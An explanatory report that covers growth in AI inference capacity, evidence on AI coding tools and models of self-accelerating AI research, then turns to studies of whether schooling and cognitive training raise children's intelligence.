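The capacity of the world's AI chips to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 18 November 2026. Epoch combined data on chip sales with its Inference Performance Index. The ratio of the two growth figures implies that a unit of arithmetic could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

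Memory helps explain how this can happen. Nvidia's B300 has 50 per cent more memory than the B200, but in the V4 Pro tests it could keep about twice as much user text ready for reuse, 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. The model's parameters take up the same space on both chips, so all the extra memory can hold user text. Memory is also expensive, making up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

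A forecast based only on the growth in arithmetic would therefore have underestimated how many agents the hardware could run. But the 4.6-fold growth is in throughput, and most of it could have gone into running more agents at the same speed rather than making each agent faster. Artificial Analysis separates the two in its benchmark by setting targets for each agent's output speed and first-token delay, then counting how many agents a system can support per megawatt while meeting those targets.

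### Is a faster mind a more capable one?

A mind that runs k times as fast does k times as much thinking before a deadline. If it solves a share F(t) of problems within t hours at its original speed, it solves F(k × t) of them within t hours at the faster speed. The gain therefore depends on how many more problems the extra thinking solves.

Suppose someone solves 40 per cent of a set of problems in 8 hours, 60 per cent in 80 hours and 70 per cent with unlimited time. If they worked ten times as fast, they would solve 60 per cent in an 8-hour day. If they worked a million times as fast, they would still solve only about 70 per cent.

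Deadlines matter a lot in practice, however, especially when a rival sets them. If a security team takes a month to find and fix a flaw but an attacker exploits it in a week, the fix comes too late to prevent the attack. A team working ten times as fast would finish in three days, so speed alone could decide whether the attack succeeds.

A mind that can learn can also use unlimited time to become more capable. Ten days at a thousand times normal speed would give a person about 27 years to study, and years of study often let people solve problems they couldn't solve at first. Current language models usually keep the same parameters while they work, so what they learn on a task has to fit in their text and notes. With extra speed, they would therefore probably reach the limit of what they can do sooner than a person would.

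Some work also depends on things that faster thinking doesn't speed up, such as slow tests, deliveries or other people's replies. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, faster thinking can at most double the project's speed, by Amdahl's law. *Why AI may not foom*, an older essay that argues against a sudden leap in AI capability, gives the example of a programmer who spends 5 per cent of the time looking through code. Making that step instant would speed up the programmer's work by only about 5 per cent.

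### From more code to more software

Companies have now used AI coding tools for long enough to show how much speeding up one step of the work speeds up the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers propose each set of changes to a shared project as a pull request. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

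Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. He's team compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and found that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Adopting the tools raised output by about 12 per cent at first, and the gain then grew as developers used them more.

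Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods gave average adoption effects of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was also much larger in projects created since 2022 (44 per cent) than in older ones (12 per cent, not significant).

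Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so Claude Code spending per pull request increased about twelvefold.

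Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The proportion of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The study didn't measure outages, how easy the code will be to maintain, or the value of the new features.

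Human review has declined outside this company too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that across public projects from 224 organisations, human review generally fell as signs of AI automation increased.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub to compare users of AI tools with similar developers who didn't use them. Autocomplete raised coding activity, measured in saved changes, by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. But according to an MIT Sloan article on the paper, the 180 per cent gain in coding led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't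 rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI work substitutes for human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useless except in fixed proportions. A standard formula shows what such a low value implies:

output = (½ × AI work^ρ + ½ × human work^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If AI work and human work have equal weights and both start at 1, raising AI work to 2.8 while human work stays the same raises output by 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the result is close to the 30 per cent gain in releases.

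Neither study randomly assigned the tools, and the best experimental evidence concerns older autocomplete tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that access to such a tool increased completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. It therefore seems likely that the tools cause developers to complete more tasks, but the size of the effect with current agents is much less certain. The bottleneck could ease if automated review becomes good enough, or if companies reorganise their work around it.

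### Researchers and experiments in AI research

AI research needs people or copies of a model to think of improvements, and computing power to test them. Most of the computing already goes on tests and other preparatory work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

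If AI supplied a thousand times as much research labour but the computing for experiments stayed fixed, the result would depend almost entirely on how well labour can replace computing. The same formula, with equal weights, gives the following gains.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in research output from 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 2 | 266× |

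If the elasticity is high, more thought could make up for fewer experiments, for example by choosing better ones, finding errors before a run starts or learning more from each result. With a low elasticity, most new ideas would have to wait for chips. Nobody has a reliable figure for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate one in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Both also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. The 0.25 figure for software development can't settle the question, because most of the human part of that work wasn't experiments.

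### The case for self-accelerating progress

Forethought argues that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, software progress could speed itself up even if no one added any chips. Better software lets the same hardware run more or better automated researchers, who then improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones are harder to find.

In a simple model, doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of automated research. Progress then continues at a steady pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. If it takes less than that, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. *Why AI may not foom* reached the same condition by sorting possible improvements into tiers of increasing difficulty.

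Economists describe this with the return to research, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Each software doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. At r = 1.2 this is 1.78 times as much work, but twice as much research is under way, so each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took six months, ten would take about three years. At r = 0.8, each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last, and ten would take about twelve years.

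To decide which case applies, Forethought compared how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew. It estimated that efficiency was doubling about every six months, which is between the roughly eight months for training efficiency and the four months for the cost of running models. It measured effort by the number of human researchers and found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which implies that r is above 1.

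This comparison probably overstates the return. Researchers also had far more computing for experiments each year, and some of the progress that Forethought credits to people may have come from the extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and computing as research effort. They take algorithmic efficiency and research effort each to have grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1, on the boundary.

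Forethought thinks that progress could get around the two main bottlenecks. Fixed computing power limits the number of experiments, but more efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. Training a new model may take months, but the same efficiency gains can shorten the training. This answer depends on researchers being able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller experiments. It works much less well if the benefits of important improvements appear only at the largest scale, as the Transformer's advantage over older designs largely did. Researchers would then have to keep testing at the full size of their hardware, however efficient their methods became.

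### How close is the feedback to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues turned the question into a condition that companies could measure. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if human labour, computing and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

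The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second term is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on it. The third is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The paper puts this number at 6.5. With a return of 1, each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

The figure of 6.5 comes from how index scores rise with training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute would. They acknowledge this may be wrong if algorithms improve efficiency more at large scale than at small.

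The threshold also depends on how fast research effort has grown. If effort had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, each point would have to add about 23 per cent. Effort may well be growing faster now, since Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month.

To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of early AI coding tools had not clearly shown any gain in engineering productivity, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the threshold of 15. The true figure is probably lower, because staff were judging their own productivity and labour is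 only one part of research effort.

However, a recent change might not show up in an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. Their calculation is therefore decent evidence that progress did not sustain its own acceleration over the whole period, but weak evidence about the latest models.

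Crossing the threshold need not lead to an unlimited explosion either. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Progress might speed up for a while, but even if that process no longer needed any computing, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up work that can be checked easily and reliably, such as optimising code, before it speeds up research that depends on judgement. Capabilities in mathematics and programming could then rise quickly while those needed for most other work improved much more slowly.

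The pace of AI progress alone is not enough to tell whether that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. It can also arise when several organisations share improvements, even if none of them could sustain it alone.

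More direct evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, then comparing how much progress they make. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could run a cheaper version by varying the number of AI agents instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

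## Whether schooling raises children's intelligence

Schooling fairly clearly raises children's scores on intelligence tests, but it is much harder to tell whether it raises their general ability. The best evidence comes from laws and birthdays that happened to give similar children different amounts of schooling, since nobody can ethically assign years of school at random, as a company can with computing power.

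### Why the plain correlation proves little

On average, people with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) gives three possible reasons. Schooling might raise ability, abler children might stay in school longer, or something else, such as parents' income, might increase both.

More able children tend to stay in school longer. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), Ritchie, Bates and Deary found that among about 1,000 Scots born in 1936, IQ at age 11 had a correlation of 0.42 with the years of education they went on to complete.

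Genetic evidence suggests that intelligence and schooling each increase the other. Anderson, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, estimated both effects using Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants to test for causation. An extra 15 IQ points led to about 1.8 more years of schooling, and 3.6 more years of schooling seemed at first to add about 16 IQ points. But 125 of the 148 variants behind the second estimate explained more of the variation in intelligence than in schooling, so they may have lengthened people's education by making them more intelligent. With only the other 23 variants, the gain fell to about 8.6 points, or 2.4 per year of schooling.

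The correlation can also change while the effect of schooling stays the same, because it depends on which students a country's schools select. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* (2023) reports a steady long-term decline in the correlation among Norwegian men. This might only mean that longer education became easier to get.

### Separating cause from selection

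Most school systems admit children by date of birth, so two children born a day apart can start school a year apart. Within one grade, everyone has had the same amount of school, so the difference in scores between older and younger pupils shows the effect of age. Researchers extend that age trend to the next grade up. If the children there score higher than the trend predicts, the gap is an estimate of what a year of school adds. The method assumes that the age trend would have continued unchanged past the cutoff, which is hard to test.

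Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but its municipalities made the change in different years between 1955 and 1972. In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, Brinch and Galloway compared the IQ scores of men from municipalities that had just made the change with those of men the same age from municipalities that had not. The army had tested the 107,223 men, born from 1950 to 1958, at about age 19.

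The reform raised the average score by 0.60 points and average schooling by only 0.163 years, since many boys already stayed on voluntarily. The effect of one year is the ratio of the two:

gain per year of school = gain from the reform / years added by the reform = 0.603 / 0.163 = 3.7 points

With its margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 1.9 to 5.5 points, and other versions of the analysis gave between 2.4 and 4.7. A plain regression of IQ on schooling gave 5.1 points, so selection seems to have inflated the simple comparison by about a third. As a check, Brinch and Galloway repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened two years earlier or later, and found no significant effect in either case.

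Dividing the gain in scores by the gain in schooling assumes that the reform raised scores only by lengthening education. The reform also set a standard academic curriculum, and if better teaching raised scores too, 3.7 points is too high an estimate for an extra year of school. The estimate also applies only to boys who would otherwise have left school early.

Some researchers instead compare people who had the same IQ score as children but later got different amounts of education. These comparisons can include university, which isn't compulsory, but they aren't natural experiments, because people choose how long to study.

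### How many points a year of school adds

*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets with 615,812 people. Each method of estimating the effect showed a gain in intelligence from an additional year of education.

| Method | People | Average age at the final test | IQ points per extra year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
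| Comparing people with the same earlier score | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Changes in compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 3.2 |
| Cutoff dates for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

The average of all the estimates was 3.4 points. Four tests for publication bias found little sign of it, and one correction for it lowered the three figures to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2.

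The table can't show whether younger brains gain more from school, because the methods were applied to different age groups, and either age or method could produce the differences. The cutoff studies concern children of about ten, the changes in the law mostly affected teenagers of about 15, and the studies that start from an earlier score often concern higher education.

Comparisons within one method are more informative. In the studies of changes to compulsory schooling laws, the gain was 1.8 points for the youngest pupils affected (aged seven and a half) and 2.2 for the oldest (19), a difference that chance could easily produce. If age explained the whole drop from 5.2 points at about ten to 2.1 at about 15, the gain would have to shrink by roughly 0.7 points for each year of age. These studies rule out a straight-line decline that steep, though few of them concern young children.

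Other differences between the methods could explain much of the gap. The cutoff studies tested children while they were still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that followed pupils into adulthood. The other studies often tested people decades later, when some of the gain may have faded. In the studies that start from an earlier score, the estimated gain per year of schooling fell from 2.2 points in people tested at 18 to 0.5 in those tested at 83. The law-change studies showed no such decline.

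The size of the gain also depends on the tests used. Nearly half of the tests in the cutoff studies covered school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and a year of school raised scores on those by 6.2 points. On the other tests, the gain was 3.8 points, much closer to the results from changes in the law.

None of these figures can be multiplied by the number of years a child spends in school to get a total gain. At 3.4 points a year, twelve years would add 41 points, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains accumulate from year to year, and they suspected that later years add less.

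### Measurement error in studies of higher education

The lowest figure in the table, 1.2 points, may still be too high, because a test taken in childhood is an imperfect measure of ability at 18. Suppose two people both scored 110 at age ten, and only one went to university. That person was probably already more able at 18, because universities select on ability that the early test missed. Comparing people with the same early score then counts part of this difference as an effect of education.

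The size of the error follows from three correlations. If education has no effect at all, the method still reports

false effect = k × r × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × r²)

where ρ is the correlation between the childhood score and true ability at 18, r is the correlation between that ability and years of higher education, and k is its correlation with the adult score. The result is in standard deviations. With plausible values of 0.84 for ρ, 0.5 for r and 0.8 for k, the false effect is 0.14, or about 2.1 IQ points per standard deviation of higher education. If that standard deviation is three years, the method reports a gain of 0.7 points a year where there is none.

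Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, using data from the 1970 British Cohort Study, one of the datasets in the 2018 analysis. They also corrected for an error in the opposite direction. Many able people got full marks on the adult test, a short numeracy assessment, so it couldn't measure any further improvement. After both corrections, the estimated effect of higher education fell from about 1 point a year to 0.4, and the first two years seemed to add more than later ones.

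This result comes from one dataset and relies on the strong assumption that numeracy measures adult intelligence. But the other studies in the 2018 analysis that used this method hadn't corrected for the error either. The estimates from cutoff dates and changes in the law avoid this problem because they don't use an earlier test to remove selection.

### Reasoning and memory as well as knowledge

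In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) examined fluid intelligence and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), as well as vocabulary and general knowledge, where gains from school would be unsurprising. They studied 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11 in grades three to five, and separated the effect of a school year from that of getting older.

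| Ability | Gain from a school year, in standard deviations | In IQ points | Compared with a year of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystallised intelligence | 0.22 | 3.3 | 1.1 times |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.14 | 2.1 | 0.54 times |
| Working memory | 0.14 | 2.1 | 2.2 times |

The three effects of schooling did not differ significantly from one another. The working-memory result needs the most caution because it comes from a single task.

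Judd and colleagues also found no sign that the benefit of schooling depended on a family's income, education and neighbourhood, or on the child's genetic score for cognitive ability. School seems to have raised all children's scores by about the same amount, leaving the gaps between them unchanged. The results don't rule out an interaction between schooling and these factors of up to 0.02 standard deviations a year, which could add up to 0.1 over five years.

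*The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* made a finer comparison and got a different result for fluid intelligence, finding that extra school days did not raise scores on spatial and logic tests. It compared young men who had spent different numbers of days in school when they sat a military test. The test dates were effectively random after adjusting for each man's birthday, home parish and expected graduation date. Ten extra school days raised scores on synonyms and technical comprehension by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation. Over a 180-day school year, that would come to about 2.7 IQ points, close to the American result for crystallised intelligence.

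The two findings could both be right. Ten-year-olds may still be learning habits of reasoning that young men near graduation have already acquired, and a few weeks of school may be too little to affect those habits. The 2018 analysis doesn't help much, because its fluid category includes memory and speed as well as reasoning. In the law-change studies, a year of school added 2.3 points on fluid tests and 1.0 on crystallised ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, but the difference was not significant.

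Familiarity with tests might explain some of the gains, since pupils spend years answering timed written questions, and people generally score higher the second time they take an intelligence test. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because general practice at sitting tests should have helped the young men with logic as well as synonyms. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) also reports, based on changes in school-leaving age in several countries, that education affects how well people navigate in a video game. Schools don't test pupils on anything like that, though longer education could also lead to jobs and hobbies that involve more practice with maps or screens.

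*Assigned vs. observed relative age* (2026) found that third-graders who were young for their grade did better on every cognitive measure than second-graders who were old for theirs. This is consistent with an effect of schooling, but it is weaker evidence than the cutoff studies because bright children are more likely to start school early.

### General ability or specific skills

A higher IQ score could mean that general ability has risen, or that several separate skills have improved and raised the total. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who identified the general factor, g, thought that education strongly influenced specific abilities but normally had little or no influence on g. Ritchie and colleagues tested his idea on the Scots born in 1936, who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and then took ten varied tests at about 70.

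They compared three models of how schooling might affect the later scores. All three have the same two parts:

g at 70 = a × score at 11 + b × years of education + remainder

score on one test = loading × g + c × years of education + remainder

A test's loading is how strongly it reflects g. In Model A, education acts only on g, so every c is zero. An extra year must then raise test scores in proportion to their loadings, so the gain is twice as large on a test with a loading of 0.8 as on one with 0.4. In Model C, education acts only on particular tests, so b is zero and scores can rise on one test without rising on another. Model B allows both kinds of effect.

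All three models fitted the data well, but Model C did best on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Model C's AIC was 9.9 points better than Model B's and 19.1 points better than Model A's. By the standard conversion, the data favour Model C over Model B by about 140 to 1.

In Model C, education had separate links with seven of the ten tests, and the strongest was with remembering a story. Two of the seven tested abstract and spatial reasoning, so the "specific" links weren't limited to school subjects. The three tests without a link all involved holding or reordering items in memory, whereas Judd and colleagues found a gain in working memory in children. An earlier study of the same Scots had found no significant link between education and reaction time.

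The case against a general effect is weaker than those odds suggest. In the main models, the score at 11 affects the later tests only through g. If the early test also measured something more specific, such as verbal skill, and children with that skill stayed in school longer, the difference could appear in the models as an effect of education. When the researchers adjusted each of the ten tests separately for the score at 11, Model C still fit better than Model A by 14.3 points, but it fit better than Model B by only 1.8, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. The data are therefore strong evidence that some of the gains are specific, but only weak evidence that none are general.

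People in this study also chose how long to stay in education, so the measurement error that Eriksson's team described could affect its results. A general gain might have existed at age 20 and faded by 70.

The natural experiments provide less evidence on whether schooling improves g or several skills separately. Judd and colleagues combined their tasks into a single score for g and found that schooling raised it by 0.136 standard deviations, about as much as it raised fluid intelligence. But that score is a weighted combination of the tasks, so it would go up in either case. Unlike the Scottish study, theirs didn't compare the two explanations. Most studies in the 2018 analysis looked at individual tests, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob concluded that they couldn't tell which kind of ability had improved.

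For many purposes, it matters more whether the extra IQ points help people in later life. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested this directly. Raising the school-leaving age in Britain improved health as well as test scores, but the better health could have come from higher incomes or other benefits of staying in school.

### Rising and falling scores in whole populations

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend named the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation. Some of the largest gains were on tests of abstract reasoning, which depend little on knowledge. Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent than their parents, and concluded that the tests measured something only weakly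 related to intelligence.

Longer schooling explains part of the rise. Scores among the Norwegian men grew by about 0.2 points a year, or 1.6 points from those born in 1950 to those born in 1958. Brinch and Galloway attribute over a third of this to the school reform, which had an effect of 0.6 points. However, only three-quarters of the men lived in municipalities that made the change during those years, which lowers the share to about 28 per cent. Scores have also risen in poorer countries. *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* (2020) reports a rise of 1.4 points a decade among 11-year-olds, at much the same rate in different schools.

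The trend later reversed in Norway, where men's scores peaked among those born in the mid-1970s and then fell, according to Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg's *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so the main cause can't be immigration or changes in which families had children. Young Norwegians were not getting less schooling while scores fell, so years of schooling can't explain both the rise and the fall. Scores have also declined in Denmark and Finland.

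The change in scores doesn't look like a simple change in g either. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts et al., 2004) compared generations on the separate parts of several test batteries. If only g had risen, people from different generations with the same level of g should have scored alike on each part. They didn't, because some parts had become easier or harder relative to the others. An average score of 100 in 1950 therefore reflects a different mixture of abilities than an average score of 100 today.

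One study of the COVID-19 school closures leaves it unclear whether lost schooling lowers intelligence test scores. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*, tested German secondary pupils in 2020 and found substantially lower scores than in similar pupils from 2002 and 2012. Many of the pupils had spent about half their usual time on schoolwork during the closures. However, every pupil in the country had lived through the pandemic, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. When the researchers retested the pupils in 2021, after another disrupted year, scores had changed by about as much as usual, so the pupils had neither fallen further behind the earlier groups nor caught up. If lost schooling had caused the first drop, the second disrupted year might have caused another, although schools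 were better prepared by then.

### Schooling and the structure of the brain

If schooling improves how well people think, it must change their brains, but the change may be too fine for a scanner to detect. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, used a 1972 law that raised the school-leaving age in Britain from 15 to 16 for everyone born on or after 1 September 1957. They compared brain scans taken decades later from people born on either side of that date. The extra year had no detectable effect on the brain's volume, surface area, cortical thickness or wiring, or on any individual region they examined.

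The study is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, because most people in the sample would have stayed in school until 16 anyway. The law kept only about 10 per cent of them in school for longer. If the extra year had enlarged some feature of the brain by 0.3 standard deviations in those people, the difference between the two groups would be only 0.03 standard deviations. A typical comparison used about 5,100 people, and with a sample that size, chance alone would produce differences of about 0.03.

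In the same sample, people with more education did have brains with a larger surface area, but the natural experiment suggests that schooling was not the cause. More probably, children with larger brains tend to stay in education slightly longer. *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging* (2025), which draws on long-running studies in 33 countries, found that education was twice as strongly linked to the volume inside the skull as to the size of brain regions involved in memory. The skull reaches its full volume in childhood, so later schooling can hardly have enlarged it.

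Learning can change the brain in the short term. *Experience-dependent cortical plasticity in response to formal schooling* (2026) reviews studies in which intensive reading lessons increased grey matter or thickened the cortex in children with reading difficulties, though one study found no such change. The effects of training on brain structure usually fade, often before the skill does, so scans taken in late middle age could miss changes that were visible at 16.

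School can also have lasting benefits without slowing brain aging. Lövdén and colleagues conclude that education raises the ability people reach in early adulthood but has almost no effect on how fast they decline later. Someone who starts higher and declines at the same rate takes longer to reach the point at which doctors diagnose dementia. This could reconcile the brain scans with *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk* (2026), which reports less dementia among people affected by the same 1972 law.

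## Whether reasoning can be trained directly in children

A school year combines lessons, homework, tests and classmates, so it is hard to tell which of these raises IQ scores. Training programmes are simpler to study because a child practises one kind of mental task for a few hours over some weeks, and researchers can choose at random who gets the practice. Such programmes usually improve performance on similar tasks (near transfer), but researchers disagree about whether they also improve reasoning or schoolwork that the child did not practise (far transfer).

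### What a good trial needs

Children tend to score higher when they retake a test, so every trial needs a control group. But if the control children do nothing special, the trained children also get more attention and more time on a computer, and perhaps believe they ought to improve. An active control group, which spends the same time on another engaging activity, removes most of these differences.

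The choice of control group can double the apparent benefit of working-memory training. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Among adults, the average gain in non-verbal ability was 0.20 standard deviations (3 IQ points) against untreated control groups, but 0.10 against treated ones, according to *Working memory training in healthy young adults*.

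Trials should end by testing each ability with several tests the children haven't practised. Many trials rely on Raven's matrices, in which the child chooses the piece that completes a pattern. By one estimate, fluid intelligence accounts for only 64 per cent of the variance in scores on these puzzles, so a child could improve at them without reasoning better in general. Gains on three or four different reasoning tests would be much more convincing, especially if they lasted a year.

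Small trials are particularly misleading. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) found in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that a typical trial had about 20 people per group. In a trial that small, chance often produces a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and only differences above about 0.6 are statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, a measured gain must be at least about three times too large to be significant. Detecting an effect of 0.3 reliably takes about 175 people per group.

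In the 2016 meta-analysis, the five largest gains in adults' non-verbal ability all came from studies that had fewer than 20 people in each group and used a single test of that ability. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, and nobody could explain why.

### Working memory

Working memory looks like a promising target for training because people who can hold more in mind tend to be better at reasoning, maths and reading. To solve a matrix puzzle, for example, a child has to remember one rule while looking for the next.

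In the meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, the benefit shrank as the tests became less like the training. Compared with active controls, training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks very similar to the practised ones and by about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that the average gain in verbal and non-verbal ability, reading and arithmetic was below 0.1.

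A large German trial found much broader benefits. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) studied 572 first-graders aged six and seven in Mainz. Fifteen of the 31 classes, chosen at random, used Cogmed, a commercial working-memory program, for half an hour a day on 25 school days. The other 16 classes had their normal lessons, mostly maths and German, so the trial measured the benefits of the training relative to the teaching it replaced.

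Most of the exercises targeted the children's visuospatial working memory, which improved by 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations and stayed higher for a year. Other abilities improved only later.

| Test | After 4–5 weeks | After 6 months | After 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | no clear gain | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Raven's matrices | no clear gain | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Reading | no clear gain | no clear gain | 0.23 |
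| Resisting an automatic response | no clear gain | no clear gain | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic | no clear gain | no clear gain | no clear gain |

Three years after the training, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter a Gymnasium, the academic type of German secondary school. That is half the gap between children whose mothers had a university degree and those whose mothers did not.

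The gains in reasoning and reading are less certain than those in geometry. The reading gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the Raven's gain was not significant under the strictest version of that correction. The Gymnasium result comes from parents' reports on 69 per cent of the children. After allowing for the small number of classes, its margin of error runs from about 2 to 29 points. Teachers also knew which classes had trained, and usually taught the same children for four years. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed teachers' attitudes and behaviour, which could have helped the children in ways unrelated to working memory.

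### Reasoning

Other programmes have children practise reasoning itself. The German psychologist Karl Josef Klauer designed one that teaches them to look systematically for similarities and differences in the features of objects, such as colour, and in the relations between them, such as one being larger than the next. A typical course has 120 problems over ten lessons. *Inductive Reasoning* (2008), by Klauer and Gary Phye, combined 74 experiments involving nearly 3,600 children and found average gains of 0.52 standard deviations on intelligence tests and 0.69 in learning school subjects.

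Klauer's programme teaches the same comparisons that intelligence tests require in matrices, number series and odd-one-out questions. The 0.52 gain on these tests is therefore mostly evidence of near transfer. The gain in school subjects is harder to explain that way, but Klauer and his collaborators did much of the research, so independent trials with active controls would be valuable.

Sissela Bergman Nutley and colleagues ran a better-controlled trial with 101 four-year-olds, described in *Gains in Fluid Intelligence After Training Non-Verbal Reasoning in 4-Year-Old Children* (2011). The children trained on a computer for 15 minutes a day over 25 days, or about six hours. One group practised non-verbal reasoning, another practised working memory and a third did both. A fourth group also did both kinds of exercise, but the program kept them easy.

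The children who practised reasoning improved more than that fourth group on a combined measure of several reasoning tests, so they probably didn't just learn a trick specific to one test. Those who practised working memory improved on working-memory tests but not at solving problems. These results suggest that six hours of practice can improve reasoning about patterns at age four, but the tests came soon after the training and were of the same broad kind as the exercises.

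Allyson Mackey and colleagues reported a far larger effect in *Differential Effects of Reasoning and Speed Training in Children* (2011). Children aged seven to nine from poor families played commercial games for an hour twice a week over eight weeks. One group's games required planning and combining several rules, and the other's required fast reactions, so each group was an active control for the other. The reasoning group gained about 10 IQ points on a non-verbal test and the speed group became faster, but neither group improved at the skill the other had practised.

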